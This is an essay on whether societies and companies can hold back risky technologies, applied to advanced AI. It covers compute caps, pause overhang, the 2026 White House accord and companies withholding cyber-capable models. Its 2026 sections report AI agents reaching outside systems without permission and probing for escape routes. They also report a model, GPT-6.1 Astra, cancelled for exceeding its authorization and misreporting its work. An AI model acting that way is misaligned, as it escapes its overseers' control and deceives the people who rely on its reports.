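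RAND researchers think somebody might create mirror life because they reject the evidence that it is dangerous, or because they believe it would make a controllable weapon, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. The researchers advise the United States to work with China on prevention now, because containment might be impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

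| Technology | Likely gainer | Reason for restraint | Duration | Present state (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A few would-be parents; clinics | Danger to the child; human dignity | Since 1997 | No confirmed birth; illegal in many countries |
| Heritable gene editing | Couples whom embryo testing cannot help; start-ups; perhaps parents seeking enhancement | Danger to children and descendants; fear of eugenics | Decades, with a known breach in 2018 | Illegal in about 70 countries; start-ups doing laboratory research |
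| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, later drug companies | Fear that altered microbes would escape | About seven months, then strict rules for several years | In wide use |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Chemical and appliance makers | Damage to the ozone layer | Since 1978 in American spray cans; worldwide treaty since 1987 | Almost entirely replaced |
| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | The Soviet military | Treaty signed in 1972 but secretly broken | None | Treaty in force without routine inspections |
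| Mirror life | Scientists; possibly drug makers or a weapons programme | Possible mass death and ecological collapse | Since December 2024 | Not yet feasible; no US federal funding; no global ban |

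## How far AI resembles these technologies

AI companies have products and customers, which the scientists who gave up on mirror life did not. Even so, AI Impacts studied its three cases partly to learn what might hold back dangerous AI, and Korzekwa, Heninger and Maas have each set out which lessons they think apply to AI. They wrote in 2022 and 2023, and some of their assumptions are already out of date.

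The table compares the most capable AI systems with the three cases.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Solar geoengineering | Covid challenge trials | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can go ahead | Utilities with a government licence | Large countries | Drug companies and public laboratories, if a review board agrees | A few companies now; more if costs fall or systems leak |
| Who captures the gain | Mostly the public, through cleaner air | Mostly other countries | Mostly the public; perhaps billions of dollars for the company | Developers and early users keep a larger share |
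| How visible the work is | Hard to hide | Flights are easy to detect | Regulators see the results | Data centres are visible, but their purpose is not |
| Whether development needs deployment | Yes, builders learn by building | Partly, since small trials cannot show the global effects | Partly | Uncertain, perhaps very little |
| Harm from one failure | A contaminated region | Possibly worldwide | A volunteer's death and lost trust in vaccines | Possibly worldwide |

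### Who can build it, and who would notice

In his study of geoengineering for AI Impacts, Heninger lists five similarities with research into more capable AI:

- The benefits to the world could be orders of magnitude greater than the direct cost.
- One actor could do something that affects everybody.
- The rules are unclear or do not exist.
- The cost keeps most actors out, but countries below the very largest could still pay it.
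- Economic growth and technical progress will let more actors in, and they will do so faster for AI because computers get cheaper faster than aircraft do.

These similarities explain why both technologies worry people, but they give little reason to expect that what stopped geoengineering would also stop AI. Sceptical climate scientists could keep geoengineering research short of funds because it depended on public money. AI companies raise their money privately, so scientific advisers can't block it. Geoengineering start-ups have begun to raise private money too, but far less of it. E&E News' *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions* reports that Stardust's $75 million is nearly 65% of all investment in the sector, which puts the total at about $115 million.

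Heninger is more hopeful in his later essay for AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. At several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so few companies have to cooperate for a rule to be effective. He accepts that AI researchers can work remotely more easily than most, but he points out that governments can prosecute people as well as inspect buildings. The United States tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried even though he had moved to the Bahamas with his business.

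He also accepts that an AI system is easy to transmit once it exists, because it is software. This is a bigger problem than the location of researchers. Someone who steals the plans for a reactor still has to spend years building it, but someone who steals a trained AI system needs only enough computers to run it. Governments would therefore have to apply most of their controls before a developer finishes training a dangerous system.

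Korzekwa thinks the lessons of nuclear power will transfer better if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment, as it does so far. But he adds that outsiders can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. It would be much easier for an inspector to count the chips than to find out what they are computing, so limits on the amount of computation are more practical than limits on particular kinds of AI.

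*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed a limit of this sort. Governments would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a single neural network, and verify the cap with security features in the hardware. Aguirre suspected that about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, might be the boundary between systems that match people and systems that surpass them. Companies have since trained systems far more capable than GPT-4. A cap at that level would now mean withdrawing products that people use every day, which is much harder than preventing something new.

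The public also finds it harder to intervene in AI than in nuclear power. Residents of Wyhl knew where the reactor would be built and could occupy the site. Undark's *For Science That Comes With Risks, a Key Question* (2024) lists AI, solar geoengineering and research on dangerous microbes as fields where small groups of scientists, executives or officials often decide in private which risks are acceptable.

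### A much larger incentive

In 2023 Korzekwa compared the value at stake in the three cases, which ran to trillions of dollars, with annual AI funding of about $100 billion. The comparison suggested that people had already resisted incentives that were large by the AI industry's standards.

That figure is now far too low. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This total is not fully comparable with the earlier figure because it includes data centres for ordinary cloud computing. But it is more than a third of the $2 trillion Korzekwa gives for world defence spending.

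The change considerably weakens the argument from the historical cases. The trillions were benefits to society, and the actors who held back could have captured much less. AI Impacts puts the gain to a large country from geoengineering at about $10 billion a year, and four companies now plan to spend over 70 times as much in a single year. The cases show that actors can resist incentives worth billions to them, or perhaps tens of billions, but include no example of anyone resisting hundreds of billions.

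Korzekwa expected AI developers to capture the value of their technology more easily than developers of nuclear power or geoengineering could, though he was unsure how AI compared with new drugs. He cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which looks modest by today's standards, as evidence that companies believed AI would be profitable.

However, spending reflects what executives hope to earn, or fear losing to a rival, and they may be wrong. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and then cancelled many of them. The higher spending also undermines one of Heninger's similarities, because AI benefits 100 times greater than $725 billion would exceed $72 trillion a year, more than half of the world's economic output.

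Maas had doubts about AI even before the spending rose. In *Paths Untaken* he named several features that seem to have helped individual states or institutions to give up a technology:

- development took a long time, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- a single institution firmly controlled the work;
- the public disliked the technology.

Maas thought these features were absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that allowed countries to ban weapons together. The first of these features has become weaker still, because companies now sell each generation of AI while they develop the next. Several companies compete at the frontier, so no single institution could end the work by losing interest, as a defence ministry can with a weapon. Maas concluded that history offers no reliable blueprint for restraint but does show where lawyers might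 intervene, for example by changing how policy-makers see AI or by redirecting investment in hardware.

A good substitute would reduce the temptation, as it did for the makers of chlorofluorocarbons, and Aguirre thinks one exists. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he argues that the real danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a limited degree, and expects it to provide almost everything people want. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but thinks waiting is still better because people could build the more powerful systems later, once they knew how to do it safely.

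People who died during the delay would not benefit, an objection that advocates of challenge trials also make. Tool AI is also a better substitute for autonomous systems from society's point of view than from an individual company's. If autonomous systems can do a job more cheaply, a firm that sells only tools will lose customers to any rival that ignores the limit.

### Development without deployment

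Engineers learn to build reactors cheaply by building them, so opponents of nuclear power slowed its development by preventing construction. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in a similar way. Developers may be able to make a system more dangerous while hardly deploying it. Nobody has drawn a clear line between testing a system and deploying it, and a company might learn enough from safe products to build an unsafe one.

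A ban on selling advanced AI would hurt developers, since sales help pay for the next system and persuade investors to provide more money. But a well-funded company could still use an unreleased system in its own research, and rules that apply only to sales would not cover that use.

In medical research, ethics review boards judge an experiment before it begins, and Korzekwa suggests considering something similar for AI. In the comments on a forum version of his essay, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a reader called drug regulation a useful comparison because it covers research and development as well as the finished product. The reader doubted that anyone could write precise rules for what an AI may be able to do during training. Korzekwa replied that a board relies less on a precise definition of what is forbidden, because its members can use their judgement.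 The difficulty is then finding members who know what to look for.

Such a board would probably be cautious. Korzekwa sees no reason why asymmetric blame would work differently for AI, although he is not sure that governments will create regulators with those incentives. People who think current development is reckless would see a bias towards refusal as an advantage.

### When the nuclear standard is too low

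Korzekwa's most serious doubt is whether the world could tolerate as much failure with AI as with nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But he writes that if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, norms and regulations that worked as well as they have for nuclear power "still will not be adequate".

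Suppose 100 powerful AI systems each had the same yearly chance of a disaster as a nuclear reactor, which is about 1 in 5,000 by Devanney's count of three disasters in about 15,000 reactor-years. Over 50 years the AI systems would run for 5,000 system-years, and the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A country with 100 reactors could survive an accident on the scale of Fukushima, at great expense, but the world might not survive an AI disaster, so AI would have to meet a much stricter standard. To reduce the chance to 1%, each system would have to be about 100 times as safe as a reactor. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate for AI and failures might not be independent.

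Partial restraint would also be much less useful for AI than for nuclear power. Italy could close its reactors and spare Italians most of the risk from reactors on their own soil, even while France built more. But if one AI system could cause a global disaster, a country that refused to build it would gain little protection if another country went ahead. In this respect nuclear power is a poor model for AI, even though it is AI Impacts' best-documented example of governments rejecting a working technology.

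This argument holds only if a single system could do that much damage, which Korzekwa presents only as a possibility. If harm from AI instead grows gradually with the number of systems in use, an imperfect restriction would still prevent a corresponding share of it.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Some people who worry about AI still oppose a pause because of "overhang". If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, chips would have kept improving, so developers could immediately train much larger systems than before. Capabilities might jump to where they would have been without the ban. Safety researchers would then have had less time to study the most advanced systems, and society less time to adapt to them, than if progress had been steady.

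In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and 21 of AI Impacts' own case studies. He concluded that none showed overhang, meaning a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because an important input had improved.

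The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Heninger adds that so little money goes into land speed records that nobody had much reason to try a jet engine sooner.

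The capacity of optical cables did return to its old trend after a pause, but the pause was technical. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work. Heninger also considered the American prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved during those years, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. He could not find the data on production costs needed for a proper test.

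He offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. The rules on recombinant DNA, for example, remained stricter than before the 1974 pause. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that governments have restricted, and the workers are slow to return. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly. This effect would be larger for AI, whose developers are major buyers of advanced chips, than for motor racing, whose drivers buy hardly any jet engines.

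This is useful evidence against expecting a jump after a pause. But Heninger does not say how many of his graphs included a pause with an outside cause. If only a handful did, the absence of overhang among them is weak evidence. His first explanation also does not apply to a pause with a fixed end date that governments keep to.

The size of a jump would depend mainly on whether companies kept buying chips. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the middle of Barnett's range, a developer could buy four times as much for the same money after a five-year pause. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, or about sixfold a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes only about nine months.

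But the spending plans for 2026 make a larger overhang more plausible than it was when Heninger wrote. If governments paused only the training of new systems, companies could keep building data centres to run existing systems, then use all those data centres for training when the pause ended. A pause that also limited the total stock of advanced chips would reduce this risk, but would be more expensive and meet more opposition. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, but this was much too short to test either side's prediction.

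### Calls to slow down in 2026

Korzekwa's main reason for hope is that social norms can constrain a technology. He thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as villainous, as they would building an unauthorised reactor. In the forum version of his essay, he wrote that the world had not reached that point in 2023, though the public seemed ready to support concrete limits. Aguirre wrote the following year that polls showed a strong majority against building machines smarter than people.

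Korzekwa also saw a reason for pessimism in the number of people who have already invested their careers in AI, since hardly anyone worked on geoengineering while scientists kept it off limits. Even the geoengineering taboo weakened as the need seemed to grow, a change that *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, in Physics Today, attributes to worsening climate impacts, inadequate emissions cuts and volatile politics. A norm against reckless AI would have to last while the technology became more useful every year.

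In 2026 some of the people building AI began to call for a slower pace. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. The essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

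This is a significant change from 2022, when Grace complained that even people who feared AI rarely considered slowing it down. But the only commitment Anthropic made without waiting for others was to the evaluators, who can report on a company's work without slowing it. On pace, Amodei resembles a player in Grace's game who will hold back if the others do. However, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

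President Trump has refused to slow AI development. CBS News quoted him in September as saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, according to Axios, but they did not agree to limit development.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company. NDTV Profit notes that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

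The accord may help create a norm, because a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation. But in medicine and nuclear power, norms are powerful largely because they support rules that a regulator can enforce. AI Impacts notes that during the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer resisted political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the 2020 election. The agency had the legal power to refuse approval. An auditor under the accord can criticise an AI company, but the company breaks no law by ignoring the criticism.

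## AI capabilities that developers have withheld

AI companies have held back several systems that they had already built, usually without a law that required it. When a company withholds a release, its own staff can still use and improve the system. A company can also limit access by selling the system only to approved customers, or by selling everyone a version that refuses certain requests. Only stopping development delays the capability itself. Most of the known cases concern release or access, but OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, for two weeks and for 11 days.

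### Searching for strangers by face

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had developed a way to identify people from photographs but decided not to offer it. He said it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then stopped, and he feared that people would use it in very bad ways as well as good ones.

Facebook was in an even better position to build such a tool, because its users had labelled billions of photographs with names. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times journalist, later reported that Facebook engineers had tried out a hat-mounted phone that spoke the names of the people in front of it. Facebook used face recognition to suggest friends' names in photos, but never let users identify strangers with it.

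A small start-up, Clearview AI, did it instead, collecting photographs from public web pages and selling the police a search engine for faces. When Hill revealed the company's existence in January 2020, it had about three billion pictures and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its search engine in the past year. Another company, PimEyes, lets anyone search the web for a face.

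More than eight years passed between Schmidt's remark and Hill's article, but restraint does not explain the whole gap. Face recognition became much more accurate in the mid-2010s, so a start-up could hardly have built Clearview's product in 2011.

The companies also had fairly little to gain. A legal settlement in 2025 valued Clearview at roughly $225 million, which is a trivial sum for Google. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its photo labels in Illinois, where companies need people's consent before they collect data about their faces. On those figures, the legal risk from one state exceeded the value of the whole business Facebook had passed up. A start-up with no reputation and few assets had much less to lose.

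Under legal pressure, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. Several European regulators have also fined the company, but it still sells to the police. Facebook may not withhold face recognition permanently, as its executives have since discussed putting it into smart glasses.

### GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

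OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and mainly hoped to give people more time to discuss the risks.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that the gaps between versions allowed time to weigh risks and benefits. OpenAI also considered how soon others could build an equivalent, and it released the quarter-size model partly because it thought many groups could already train a similar one.

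Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and put it online in late August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and before the last stage of its release. They had already made a public copy of the training data, as Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes. *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate.

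*How to Share Dangerous AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Some of those groups also chose a staged release, so OpenAI's example had influenced groups it had no power over.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). It had held the model back for just under nine months. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it accepted that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build their own model. The absence of misuse may mean that the delay helped, but it fits at least as well with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but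 questioned the fanfare around it. Jack Clark of OpenAI defended the staged release as a precedent for more powerful models.

Five years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Even if every group had kept to OpenAI's schedule in 2019, falling costs would soon have let others reproduce the model anyway.

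### Claude Mythos

In 2026 the main worry was that AI could break into computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations, including the US government. Anthropic restricted access because of this ability, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

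Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had planned a wide release of Mythos for February 2026 but postponed it by four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra restrictions.

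Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Paying customers can use Fable, while Mythos, which lacks some of the safeguards, goes to organisations Anthropic has vetted. By default, Anthropic stores their conversations for 30 days to look for misuse.

The restrictions on Fable are narrow. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), its filters block requests to write attack code, to test systems' security by trying to break into them, and to do most biology research. A less capable Claude model answers those requests instead. Anthropic has been relaxing the limits. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version. Businesses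 outside the vetting programme can now use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws.

It is hard to know how much these limits keep from the public. In an Anthropic test with 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, the cheaper model below it, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Most of the ability therefore exists in a model that Anthropic sells widely, and the safeguards matter more than the choice of model. However, the flaws that Opus missed may be the valuable ones. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos discovered.

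Unlike a complete ban, limited access lets defenders use the system first. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Firefox, so defenders need early access to each new model.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for cyber capability. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) sets out the definition. A model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

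- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's rules call for halting further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

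The delay was short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a separate model for such work, which the company introduced in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says a limited number of security customers got it first. One project used the model on 948 possible flaws in the Linux operating system and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. Many criminals could afford that, so OpenAI had a good reason to restrict the model.

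By then a Critical rating no longer slowed releases much. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model with the same rating, to all paying ChatGPT subscribers, with the protections it had built for Astra. Both models it released in November were also rated Critical, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and one was its first public model with a "High" rating for helping to develop further AI. These releases are consistent with OpenAI's rules, which require safeguards but do not forbid the capability, so the public's protection now depends on whether the safeguards work.

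OpenAI also halted some of its training twice, after AI agents it was testing or training reached outside systems without permission. Both halts affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

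In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its systems, then repaired the flaws they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

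Soon after this second halt began, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

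Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to release the cancelled model in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic was due to go public. The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the training pauses and the cancelled model as evidence that the company was pacing its work.

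### Concern for others or self-interest?

The table compares the cases by what the developers gave up and who filled the gap.

| Case | What the developer held back | Duration | Likely gain from going ahead | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search (Google, Facebook) | Release | More than eight years before Clearview became known | Small for companies of their size | Clearview AI, PimEyes |
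| GPT-2 | Release of the full model | Just under nine months | Little, as OpenAI had no product to sell | Two students, after about six months |
| Claude Mythos | Wide release, then access to some cyber and biology functions | Four months for release; access still limited in November 2026 | Probably large | OpenAI, also for approved customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some development and release, then access to cyber functions | 27 days; access still limited in November 2026 | Probably large | Anthropic, also for approved customers |
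| OpenAI's training pauses | Development | Two weeks, then 11 days | Unknown | Rivals that kept training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | 17–47 days beyond the planned date | Modest, as GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | OpenAI itself, with GPT-6.2 Astra |

These cases pass AI Impacts' feasibility test more easily than geoengineering does, because most of the systems already existed. The training pauses are the exception, since nobody knows what the models could have done. The cases also pass the restraint test, but only under the looser definition that counts delay as restraint.

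Developers had more money at stake in 2026 than in the earlier cases. GPT-2 earned nothing, and face search would have earned Google very little. By 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for the same business customers, so even a short delay could lose sales. No company has published an estimate of what it lost. A four-month delay costs much less than four months of revenue, because customers can buy an older model in the meantime.

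The most difficult question is whether the companies acted out of concern for others. Criminals who used Mythos to attack a hospital would mainly hurt the hospital and its patients, a good example of an uninternalised downside. But the hospital might sue Anthropic, and the scandal might drive away customers. OpenAI has a similar reason to control its agents. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could sue it.

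GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest example of ethical restraint because its developer also had a commercial reason to withhold it. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work may be dangerous to other people, but it is also a bad product. A software company would postpone an accounting program with the same faults.

Limits on cyber functions are better evidence. Security firms want to buy these functions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have turned some of the firms away. Doing so still protects the companies' reputations, but partly because the public and governments would blame them for harm to strangers. Such pressure counts under AI Impacts' approach, which looks at where the obstacle came from. The same reasoning applies to Facebook, since Illinois lawmakers were thinking of the people in the photographs.

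Companies can also gain publicity from caution, because calling a model too dangerous to release tells investors that it is powerful. It is hard to test whether companies withhold models for this reason, but publicity is a poor explanation for the 2026 training pauses, which followed embarrassing failures and delayed the company's own research.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

The strongest evidence against lasting restraint is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

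Anthropic gave up its promise to stop development in the month for which it had planned the wide release of Mythos, and delayed that release at about the same time. The two decisions are compatible, because a company that holds back a finished model can keep training the next one without falling behind technically.

Anthropic's new position makes sense for a single company. If a rival is a few weeks behind, a long pause mostly changes who builds the dangerous system first. But if every company applies the same rule, only a clear leader will pause. Two evenly matched companies will both continue, even if both would prefer to stop. Grace's simple game shows how they might escape this, as long as each trusts the other to hold back. In September, Amodei tried to create that trust by calling for the industry to coordinate its pace.

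The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge can guarantee. Anthropic only had to publish a new version of its own policy, whereas Italy needed a new law to reopen the way to nuclear power after decades and two referendums.

### How long one company's restraint can matter

A capability that a company withholds stays unavailable until the company releases it or a rival supplies it, whichever happens first. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but the students at Brown supplied an equivalent after about six, so the rest of the delay made little difference.

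The best available estimates of *R* are for open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Both figures have important limits. Scores on standard tests can make an open model look closer than it is, since developers may train with those tests in mind. Cyber exercises are simpler than attacks on a real company whose staff fight back. The lag for a particular ability may differ from the average. Outsiders can only compare models they can test, so a model a company withholds may be further ahead than either figure indicates.

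Withholding a model could itself lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on the answers of better ones, a method known as distillation, which requires access to the better model. Amodei says he worries more about copies acquiring Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards than about losing business to them.

A closed competitor, however, may catch up sooner than an open one. This matters less for safety if the competitor imposes similar limits, as OpenAI and Anthropic do on cyber capabilities. In a plan for cyber defence, OpenAI expects them to spread soon beyond a few leading American laboratories.

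Anthropic had meant to release Mythos widely in February 2026, and a lag of four to seven months from then ends between June and September. Anthropic's delay ended in June, at the short end of that range, and OpenAI's delays were shorter. These episodes therefore don't show whether a company would hold back a whole model after a rival had begun to offer the same thing.

The limits on cyber functions come closer to such a test, because they were still in place in November. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that OpenAI's restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. If open models have caught up with an older restricted model, keeping that model from defenders achieves little. The companies can avoid this problem by restricting only their newest models and widening access to each one as rivals catch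 up. At the estimated lag, defenders would always have a head start of roughly four to seven months, but attackers would get each new ability within that time.

Stopping development uses up a company's lead more directly. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of a four-month lead, though the actual loss was smaller because other research continued during both. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of the second pause. A company that stopped alone for four months could also expect to lose most of its advantage over open models.
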